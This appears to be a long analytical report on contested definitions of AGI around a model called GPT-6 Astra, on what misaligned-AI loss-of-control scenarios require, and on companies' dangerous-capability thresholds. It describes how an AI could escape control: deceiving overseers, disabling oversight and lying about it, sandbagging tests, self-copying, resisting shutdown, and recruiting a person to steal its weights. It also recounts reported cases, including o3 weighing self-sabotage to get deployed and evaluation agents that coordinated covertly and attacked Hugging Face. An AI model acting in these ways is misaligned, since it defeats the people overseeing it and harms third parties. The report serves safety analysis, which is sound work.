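The published results support only a few of the battery's points. Given its FrontierMath score, Astra would almost certainly earn the 10 points for mathematics that GPT-5 earned. It would probably also earn GPT-5's 10 points for reading and writing, though the launch scores don't test those items directly. Astra's AGI Score can't be calculated from these 20 points, because the other 80 are unknown.

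Astra probably does not earn the four additional points the battery gives for keeping invented facts within 5 percent. OpenAI's launch post reports a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, but its test appears to measure false claims about what the model itself can do. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, the rate was 51 percent.

Memory is uncertain for another reason. In Codex, Astra can keep notes as a long job outgrows its context window and can search earlier parts of the job, but graders could disagree about whether such notes count as the system's own memory. OpenAI reported no test in which Astra recalls new material days later in a fresh session. In Forrester's view, what Astra learns "dies with the run".

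### Three kinds of disagreement

Some of the disagreements with OpenAI were about facts, and more testing could settle them. The Next Web reports that the journalist Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, called the practice "benchmaxxing", meaning that a company reruns tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. Vincent Sunn Chen, of the data company Snorkel AI, replied that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch and suggested that companies should say what changed. Outsiders could check the figures if they had the test questions and settings.

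A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, and the live post gave 99.9. Both are ARC Prize results, at maximum and high reasoning effort respectively, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the higher one. Taking the best of six runs overstates a model's performance, but only slightly here, because all six scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent.

Walsh's challenge about the eight-year-old is also a factual question, which someone could test by giving Astra and 100 children the same easy tasks and looking for any that most of the children manage and Astra does not. Finding a few would win Walsh his bet, but it would not settle whether Astra meets a definition that allows some failures.

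Disagreements over test conditions are different, because the parties can accept every score and still disagree about which one counts. ARC Prize and OpenAI agree that Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other, so running the test again would not settle the dispute. ARC Prize responded by publishing both scores from then on, with labels. People who need a single verdict have to choose the harness and the human baseline, preferably before they see the scores. A better model could make the choice unimportant by scoring 99 percent with the Standard harness too, which would end the dispute on this benchmark even if the two sides never agreed on the conditions.

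More testing could not settle the disagreement over which definition to use. Forrester and ARC Prize both cite the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, yet Forrester announces that AGI is here and ARC Prize declines to. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. Its first stage, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. DeepMind's Competent level covers most cognitive tasks, so a system could reach Forrester's first stage and still be far from DeepMind's Competent level. Forrester's verdict is easy to accept because its first stage requires so little, but Huang's readers would hardly have taken him to mean something so limited.

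Marcus is open to the opposite criticism. He helped write the 2025 battery but judged Astra by ten criteria from a bet. Forrester objects that several of those criteria describe superintelligence. Marcus didn't have the scores he needed to judge Astra by the battery. Huang gave no definition, so no result could have counted against him.

OpenAI later used the term AGI less prominently. At an Amazon conference on December 1, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) does not report him using the word AGI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published after the company's September pause in training, proposes that AI developers base shared safety thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls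 it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Two laboratories using the same texts and method could agree on a model's perplexity without agreeing on whether the model was AGI. Perplexity does not compare the model with people, so the laboratories would still need other tests to determine whether it had matched them.

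## What misaligned-AI scenarios require, and whether AGI definitions track it

Some researchers want to know when AGI arrives because they expect that AI systems could then escape human control. If they are right, the argument over GPT-6 Astra was about safety as well as marketing. That depends on which abilities a system would need to escape control, and whether any definition of AGI measures them.

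Most of the worry concerns misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses the word for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. For example, a system might confidently give answers that it knows are wrong but that pass its overseers' checks. "Knowingly" here also covers a model that training has taught to sincerely believe that a harmful action is good.

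### Three conditions for losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

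A misaligned-AI scenario would require a system that is able to undermine human control, has a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and is deployed in an environment that gives it the chance.

The propensity could come from a person who tells a system to evade control, but the more common worry is that training produces it by accident. In one experiment, AI systems trained with feedback on their answers became better at convincing human evaluators but not at answering correctly. In another, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

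A system's environment matters because its access and permissions limit what it can do. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels has far fewer ways to copy itself elsewhere than an agent that can rent cloud computers, even if both use the same model.

AGI definitions describe what a system can do or, in the case of the profit figure, what it can earn, so at best they could track one of these three conditions. Two systems at the same AGI level could differ completely in what they tend to do and what they can access.

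### The abilities a misaligned system would need

Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant abilities. They say the list is incomplete and that experts disagree on which combination a system would need, and how much of each ability. They define all seven by observable behavior, so a system can deceive people in their sense without being conscious. Five misalignment prerequisites, meaning abilities that harmful scenarios depend on, are enough to compare the definitions of AGI.

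A system that can plan over long periods can pursue a goal in steps that each look harmless, such as gaining access to a server this week and using it next month. A system that can't might still do harm, but people would have a good chance of stopping it after the first bad action. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible" because agents failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That judgment is a little dated, but four months later METR, using its standard method, still estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in hours, not weeks.

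Situational awareness is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, including the fact that it is being tested. It lets a system behave well under observation and differently afterwards. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that the task might be a test of its alignment and considered whether to sabotage its own performance to get deployed.

Deception lets a system hide its actions from the people who could stop it. It works better with theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

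A system that can work without a person's help becomes much more dangerous if it can also keep itself running by obtaining computers, copying itself and resisting shutdown. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on other steps toward self-copying. Bengio and colleagues also report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to open a cloud account.

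An AI that automated AI research might never try to escape, but it could lead to the other abilities sooner. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which then speed up the research further. New dangerous abilities could then appear before anyone had prepared for them. A misaligned system could also sabotage the research it was doing, including work on making its successors safe.

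*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests more specific warning signs for researchers to track, such as whether systems resist shutdown, spread copies of themselves or improve the software that surrounds the model. It also repeats Bengio and colleagues' conclusion that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control, and adds that systems already use limited versions of the relevant abilities in certain scenarios.

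### Google DeepMind's autonomy scale

Google DeepMind's levels include the most explicit account of risk among the main definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues pair their levels of ability with a second scale for the role people give an AI.

| Autonomy level | Role of the AI | Ability that makes the role likely to work | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | None | Those that exist already |
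| 1, Tool | Automates small parts of a task that a person controls | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2, Consultant | Does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | Works with a person as an equal | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | One-sided emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4, Expert | Leads, with guidance from a person | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
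| 5, Agent | Acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Greater ability "unlocks" a role, but nobody has to use an AI that way. A hospital could own an Exceptional AGI and consult it only when a doctor has a question. Morris and colleagues call capabilities prerequisites for risk and say that the interface, the task and the user also substantially affect risk. This fits well with the three conditions of Bengio and colleagues.

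The scale gives less protection in the opposite case, where people give a system full autonomy before it is ready. The column on ability predicts when a role will work well. A company that lets a Competent system act freely on its network has in practice created an Agent, and probably a worse one than Morris and colleagues had in mind.

"Levels of AGI" expects most extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, because an AI that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. At lower levels, it says, risks probably come more from what people do with AI. But deceiving someone doesn't take broad superiority. A tax adviser can mislead a client who is cleverer in every other way, because the client can't check the tax return. A system would need to be good at deception and at the task in question, and its overseers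 would need to be poor at checking that task.

They say that their definition of an Agent, the fully autonomous role, implies that the AI can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Taken literally, this means a misaligned system could never be an Agent, yet they list misalignment as one of the two risks of Agents. They presumably mean that people will give this role to systems they believe are aligned, and that this belief may be mistaken.

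Two of their other remarks make the levels a less precise guide to danger, because both concern a system's particular skills, which can differ greatly between systems at the same level. They warn that the order in which a system acquires skills may matter a great deal for safety, since strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous in a system with weak ethical reasoning. They also note that a general system at a low level may be good enough at particular tasks to take a more autonomous role in them.

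Morris and colleagues lean toward including dangerous abilities such as deception in a future AGI benchmark, because most of them also have good uses. For example, negotiators and novelists both need to know how to create a false impression. But they worry that malicious people could use a public test to improve these abilities in models.

### How Google DeepMind's safety paper uses the Exceptional level

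The company's 2025 safety paper, whose authors include Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe from the earlier framework, uses Exceptional AGI "for illustrative purposes", to give readers a concrete system to keep in mind. Shah and colleagues write that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so it is impossible to pinpoint one level at which the risks will emerge.

The level also helps define the paper's scope. Its safety measures are for conversational systems, agents, reasoning, new concepts that AI systems learn, and some kinds of AI-driven AI research. Shah and colleagues postpone work on the risks of superintelligence and of goals that drift as a system learns during use. They also postpone work on systems that edit their own weights, because they don't expect such systems in the foreseeable future.

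They describe Exceptional AGI as matching the 99th percentile of skilled adults on "a wide range" of non-physical tasks, whereas the original framework requires "most cognitive tasks". Of 1,000 such tasks, 300 might be a wide range but would not be most. The difference hardly matters in an illustration, but it would matter a great deal if a safety rule took effect at that level.

Shah and colleagues thought developers could argue that 2025 models were unable to cause severe harm even if they tried, but warned that this argument might soon stop working. The evidence for it comes from tests of the relevant abilities. A developer doesn't need to know a system's level of AGI to make the argument, and knowing the level would not be enough.

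### How the other definitions cover the five abilities

| Ability | OpenAI's five stages | OpenAI's Charter | The 2025 battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | Agents, if they must work for several days | Only as far as paid jobs need it | 1 point for planning |
| Situational awareness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No test |
| Deception | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 2 points for theory of mind, no test of deception itself |
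| Autonomous operation | Agents | "Highly autonomous" | No test |
| Automating AI research | Perhaps Innovators | One occupation among hundreds | No test |

An AI acts for its user at the third stage of OpenAI's ladder, apparently before it is AGI. The stages don't cover concealment or awareness of being tested, so a system could become much better at both without moving up. An Innovator might automate AI research, but it might equally well invent something unrelated to AI, such as a better glue.

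The Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, which seems to bring it closer to the misaligned-AI scenarios than a test of knowledge would be. But an employee who needs little supervision and stops work when told to is autonomous in the Charter's sense. The more worrying kind of autonomy is the ability to continue when people are trying to stop you, which no ordinary job requires.

AI research is also a very small part of the economy, so a system could automate all of it and still be far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work. It might reach that level soon afterwards, but the dangerous acceleration would already have begun.

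The Charter is a better guide to passive loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues distinguish from the active kind in these scenarios. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that their control wears away. This requires no deception or self-copying, only systems good enough at enough jobs for people to hand the work over, which is close to what the Charter describes. Shah and colleagues class passive loss of control as a structural risk, not as misalignment, because no single system is at fault.

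*A Definition of AGI* is the most detailed definition, but its test battery has the thinnest coverage of what misaligned-AI scenarios require. Its example of planning is a 14-day trip to three European cities with a limited choice of flights, and its example of theory of mind is a question about whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a closed can are moldy. GPT-5 earned all three points for these two abilities in 2025, though its total score was only 57 out of 100. A system that earned every other point but none of these three would score 97.

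The battery also tests long-term memory, which matters here because a system that forgets each day's work will struggle with a plan that takes months.

### Self-Sustaining AI and Recursive AI

Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend their AGI Score to measure danger. They define several other kinds of "strategically relevant AI" and say that some can arrive before or after AGI. Two of these kinds closely match the misalignment prerequisites. Self-Sustaining AI can operate on its own indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Recursive AI can do all of AI research and development without human input, and so produce markedly more advanced systems. The paper also defines AIs that can create a pandemic or wage cyberwarfare, as well as superintelligence and an AI that makes human labor obsolete.

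Self-Sustaining AI could come first. Some computer worms with little or no intelligence have spread from machine to machine, switched off security software and survived for years. An AI that did the same more flexibly would need to be good at computing, fraud and hiding, but not at music or geometry.

Recursive AI could arrive before AGI, because a system doesn't need to hear rhythms or recognise faces to design and run experiments on language models. It could also arrive after AGI, because AGI in this sense only has to match a well-educated adult, and very few well-educated adults could run an AI laboratory.

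These definitions also have gaps. No finite test can show that a system would operate "indefinitely", and "markedly more advanced" has no threshold. They are still easier to apply to safety than a total out of 100, because they describe what people fear. For example, OpenAI's automated research intern works under human direction, so it is clearly not Recursive AI, whatever its success rates.

### The case against using AGI as the alarm

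All this suggests an argument that reaching AGI is the wrong event to watch for:

1. A misaligned system would need particular abilities to escape human control.
2. A level of AGI combines many abilities into one verdict.
3. Current systems have jagged profiles, so the verdict says little about any one ability.
4. A system could therefore be dangerous before it reached the level, and it could reach the level without being dangerous.

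Few people would dispute that an AI system needs particular abilities to escape, but nobody has established how much of each is enough. Bengio and colleagues add that abilities may interact in ways not yet well understood. For example, a moderate ability to deceive might matter much more in a system that works for a month than in one that works for ten minutes.

Whether a combined verdict obscures the abilities that misaligned-AI scenarios require depends on the pass mark. If a definition required a high score on every item, any system that met it would have every ability on its list. But none of these lists includes situational awareness or self-copying, and if a definition requires only "most" tasks, a system could fail any particular one and still qualify.

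Today's systems have jagged profiles, but future ones might not. If they were about equally good at everything, a single level would be far more informative. Evidence up to late 2026 suggests that abilities remain uneven, since the same generation of models could solve research mathematics problems and still fail most freelance projects.

The case that a system could be dangerous before it reaches AGI is much stronger than the case that an AGI could be harmless. Nothing in the list of prerequisites requires a system to do most of what people can do. An AGI could be harmless, but the reason given, a lack of ability, is wrong. A system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks would almost certainly be able to plan, model other people's beliefs and write software. If it were harmless, that would probably be because of its goals or because its operators had restricted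 its access.

A defender of general levels can also argue that the most extreme scenarios require a broad range of abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would have to use several abilities in combination, in sequence, over a long period and in the real world. People would be trying to stop it, and one weakness might let them succeed. If an escape had seven stages and a system had an independent 70 percent chance of passing each, it would complete all seven about 8 percent of the time.

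This is a good reason to doubt that a very lopsided system could take over the world, but a weaker reason to wait for AGI. A system may get many attempts, and it can use people to fill its gaps. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help steal its own weights. Such a system needs breadth across perhaps seven or ten abilities, while a definition of AGI may also require history, limericks and clock faces.

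Some of the prerequisites could also distort the measurement. In certain experiments, models scored lower on tests of ability when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A system that did this deliberately and well would be rated too low under any definition that relies on tests, and the error would be largest for the systems people most need to identify.

### Do abilities rise together?

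The best objection to the argument is that if all of a model's abilities rise together, a general level is a good stand-in for each of them, including the dangerous ones. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong pattern of this kind. The published version uses scores from March 2024 for 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning.

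The models' scores on different tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A single general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent for people. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor.

Gignac and Szodorai have proposed using "AGI" as the name for this pattern rather than for a human level of ability. Psychologists speak of general intelligence in people of every ability, and on this view AI systems could also have it at any level. AGI would then be a matter of degree, so there would be no single moment when it arrived.

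Newer studies disagree about how general the pattern is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one underlying dimension explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. But it also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a test of writing code and a hard test of general knowledge. Some of its correlations may rest on as few as five models, and with so few, a measured value of 0.04 would be compatible with true values from about −0.9 to 0.9.

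*One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes one study that placed 179 models on a single scale built from 38 benchmarks and another that found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The second study used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor that explains more variation than a single average benchmark and often keeps too many. The number of factors therefore depends partly on the method. It probably also depends on the benchmarks, since models' scores can diverge in more ways across a mix of coding, vision and office work than across a set of written exams.

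Even the strongest of these correlations would not make an AGI level a good warning sign. The 12 tests Ilić and Gignac used don't measure long-term planning, deception, situational awareness or autonomous operation. They also omit spatial reasoning, which is one reason Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence". *One Capability or Many?* does mention work in which patterns across benchmark scores predicted how well models performed as agents. This is relevant evidence for the objection, but the predictions used several dimensions rather than a single level.

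A correlation of 0.73 also leaves room for a model to do well on one test and poorly on the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on one test, ahead of about 84 percent of models, has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring below average on the other. The chance is the same in both directions, so a model can also be unusually good at deceiving people while looking unremarkable in general.

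The abilities may be less closely correlated among the best models than in Ilić and Gignac's sample, which included models with anywhere from about 100 million to more than 200 billion parameters. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 5 to 15, because older children are taller and know more words, but they are almost uncorrelated among 30-year-olds. Disputes about AGI concern a handful of leading models, which may differ mostly in how their developers trained them.

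Even if skill at deception rose exactly in step with general ability, someone would still have to find out which general score corresponds to dangerous deception. That score might be far below or far above the one at which anyone would call a system AGI. Rising general scores are a reason to test for dangerous abilities more often, but they can't replace those tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

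In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board.

Nobody had settled whether these agents were AGI. Anyone who planned to start worrying when a developer credibly declared AGI would have started too late for this incident. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can do serious harm on their own without having reached a recognised level of AGI. But it harmed one company, so it doesn't show that the largest catastrophes are possible at the same stage.

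Whether the attack was a case of misalignment depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues use the word for a propensity for behavior that conflicts with what developers, users or society intend. The agents' behavior was misaligned by that standard, because OpenAI did not intend them to attack another company. Shah and colleagues also require that the system cause harm knowingly, which here depends on whether the agents had information showing that Hugging Face was a real target outside the exercise. The agents' recorded reasoning is better evidence of that than the damage is.

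METR found that the agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the evaluation scored them than to steal the answers. This resembles the experiment in which systems learned to convince their evaluators, because in both cases the systems seem to have pursued the evaluation itself rather than its purpose. The incident does not suggest a hidden long-term plan to gain power, but it doesn't rule one out in other systems, and a single incident can't show how often agents behave like this.

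OpenAI's setup also contributed to the attack. The company had given the agents a task that involved hacking, and its barriers failed. Calling the attack a containment failure is reasonable and compatible with misalignment, because the attack required both the models' propensity and the environment. Better barriers might have prevented it without any change in the models.

The attack was not a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense, because OpenAI could still act against the agents. But OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack had ended. Oversight that slow would give a more patient attacker considerable time to act.

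The incident also looks like a counterexample to the expectation that misalignment will mainly be a problem at the Exceptional level. The agents were almost certainly below that level. In the same month, even the best system on the Remote Labor Index failed most of its projects, so it is hard to believe that any system was at the 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks. A defender of the framework could reply that people set up the evaluation, so the harm came from human actions, as Morris and colleagues expect at lower levels. Measuring the agents' level more exactly would not settle this, because the disagreement is about who or what to blame.

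## Thresholds for single dangerous capabilities

The companies that build leading AI models have some safety rules that do not depend on AGI. These rules set capability thresholds, the levels of a single dangerous ability at which a company has said it will act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only abilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

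The thresholds for single abilities that companies applied in 2026 were only somewhat easier to settle than a definition of AGI, even though they don't require agreement on a list of everything people can do. Their bigger advantage is that they can lead to action before anyone has settled whether a model has crossed them.

### The wording of three thresholds

An AI that escaped human control would probably need to break into computers, hide from its overseers or speed up AI research, and at least one company has set a threshold for each of these capabilities.

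A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

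Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress due to AI. An earlier version, which ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises, was met if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company or dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now presents its thresholds as part of industry-wide recommendations.

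The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reaches the lower level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". It reaches the higher level when the company still cannot rule this out even with people monitoring the model's written reasoning.

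| Part | OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Anthropic, AI research | Google DeepMind, lower instrumental reasoning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Finding and using unknown flaws, or planning and carrying out new attacks | AI progress as a whole | Understanding its situation and evading oversight |
| Comparison group | None | The pace of progress from 2018 to 2024 | None |
| Pass mark | "Many" hardened systems | Two years of progress in one | Enough ability that the company cannot rule out a loss of control |
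| Test conditions | Tools allowed, no human help | Real research, not a test | No safeguards beyond basic oversight |
| Rule for interpreting the result | The company's overall judgment | An estimate of how much AI contributed | The company's judgment of what it can rule out |

None of the three thresholds compares a system with people, so applying them doesn't require deciding who counts as a skilled adult. OpenAI tests a model against software, which the model either breaches or doesn't. Anthropic's threshold is the only one with a number, but the quantity it applies to is very hard to measure.

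Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that this could refer to either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and clarified that it meant overall progress. The difference is large if research also depends on computing power. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' work and computing power, so that multiplying either one alone by some factor multiplies progress by the square root of that factor. Doubling researchers' productivity would then speed up progress by only 41 percent, and their productivity would have to quadruple for progress to double.

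OpenAI's Critical level for AI research is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. A model reaches it either by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. A company whose AI had tripled the pace of progress would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. Testing the model could not resolve that difference, just as it could not resolve a difference between two definitions of AGI.

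### How OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI made a formal finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), which named Astra the first model at that level.

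Standard tests contributed less to the finding than their scores suggest. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, in which a model must build attacks from known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of these flaws in training. On one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

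The more direct evidence came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

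Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks worked against browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Someone could accept all of these results and still deny that Astra was Critical, because OpenAI's experts described success against one browser and one operating system, which are not "many", and Irregular apparently had a stricter idea of a hardened target than OpenAI did. Someone who thinks Astra was Critical could answer that the two products are among the best protected in ordinary use, and that Irregular's list adds phones and databases. More testing alone would probably not settle the disagreement,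 because "many" and "hardened" are both vague.

This vagueness would be easier to fix than the vagueness in definitions of AGI. OpenAI could name 20 products and require success against five of them. A low enough number would also answer a critic who argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the Critical level sounded extremely high. The critic also worried that High, the level below, required a model to automate attacks, since AI might make human hackers far more dangerous before it automated anything.

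### Acting while the question is open

OpenAI tightened its safeguards on Astra without establishing whether the model had a critical level of ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, explained that the company required its strictest safeguards because Astra models "may have" a critical level of ability.

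A "cannot rule out" standard determines who has the burden of proof when the evidence doesn't show whether a model is above or below a threshold. If a policy has no rule for such cases, people who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about what to do. OpenAI treated the unresolved case as if Astra were above the threshold, so anyone who wanted to relax the controls had to show that it was not.

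People can act together without agreeing on the facts. Suppose precautions cost $10 million and skipping them would cost $500 million if the model turned out to be dangerous. The precautions are worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 2 percent. One expert might put the chance at 20 percent and another at 80 percent, but both should support the precautions.

OpenAI uses the same approach for smaller decisions. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also counts a model's refusals on its biology tests as correct answers, because a model that refuses might know the answer. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63 percent to 90 percent, above the warning mark of 80. Astra therefore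 exceeded the marks on three of the four tests for the High level in biology instead of two, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

The approach has two weaknesses. First, no finite set of tests can, strictly speaking, rule out an ability, and OpenAI regards any test result as a lower limit on what a model can do. OpenAI must therefore have some unstated standard for ruling an ability out, or it could not have placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High rather than Critical. Second, a precautionary label becomes less informative if a company gives it to many models. A reader who learns that Astra is High in biology doesn't learn whether it could actually help a novice make a weapon.

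It can also be unclear which rules apply while a question is open. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, though it had paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. If the rule took effect on August 7, OpenAI's compliance depends on whether those controls amounted to a Critical standard. If it took effect on September 1, OpenAI had already put the safeguards in place. A rule that gave "cannot rule out" the same consequences as a formal finding would avoid this dispute.

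Definitions of AGI don't specify what people should assume while a claim is disputed. When Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived and ARC Prize declined to agree, neither had to prove anything. A default would be hard to add, because the right one depends on which mistake is worse, and that depends on what follows from the verdict. In the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, the payment terms supplied a default that the definition of AGI lacked. OpenAI had to keep paying Microsoft until a panel verified AGI, so the burden of proof was on OpenAI.

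### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic applied its research threshold in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, 2026, and found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. Days earlier, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it had reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

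These two statements are compatible. If Claude's 26 percent took no time and people did the other 74 percent at their old speed, the whole would take 74 percent as long, a speedup of about 1.35 times. But Claude presumably helps with the work that people lead, too. If that work went 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be just over two. The 26 percent figure is therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic's research output has doubled. Output can also double without AI progress doubling, because progress depends on computing power as well.

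Anyone who applies the threshold also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Suppose a company's models improve by 20 points a year on some index, up from 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, but the company has also bought far more computing power and hired more people. If its models would have gained 14 points a year without AI's help, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.4, but if they would have gained only 10, AI has doubled it. Nobody can observe the rate without AI's help, so two people who accept every published measurement can disagree about whether the threshold has been reached.

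Experiments could narrow the range. A company could randomly assign some projects to teams without AI help and compare how long they take, although this would be expensive and would not measure how AI affects which projects people choose. The doubling must also be sustained, so a company has to wait to see whether the faster pace lasts. By then the faster research could have produced several new models.

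OpenAI reduces the delay by testing individual skills. To reach its High level for AI research, a model must help as much as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped in 2024. In one test, models look for bugs in OpenAI's own experiments that took researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78 percent, below the mark OpenAI set as a sign of High, and OpenAI concluded that it was not High. Three days later, OpenAI announced its automated research intern. Both claims can be true, since an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. The test is easier to apply than Anthropic's threshold but probably less valid, because finding bugs is only a proxy for usefulness to researchers.

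### Companies that judge themselves

The obvious objection to these thresholds is that the companies write them, run the tests, judge the results and can change the wording. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the test results and decides by "holistic judgment". OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, though a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer.

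*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

The timing of revisions is also a worry. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting it, as models approached or reached the thresholds. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by almost exactly the 2025 wording. That was better than changing the threshold just before applying it, but the company had not finished its plan for Critical models when the first one arrived.

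Revisions are not always self-serving. Anthropic's clarification in April removed an ambiguity that the company could have exploited later. A company could also promise to judge each model by the wording in force when its training began, which would let the company improve the wording without adjusting the threshold to fit a result.

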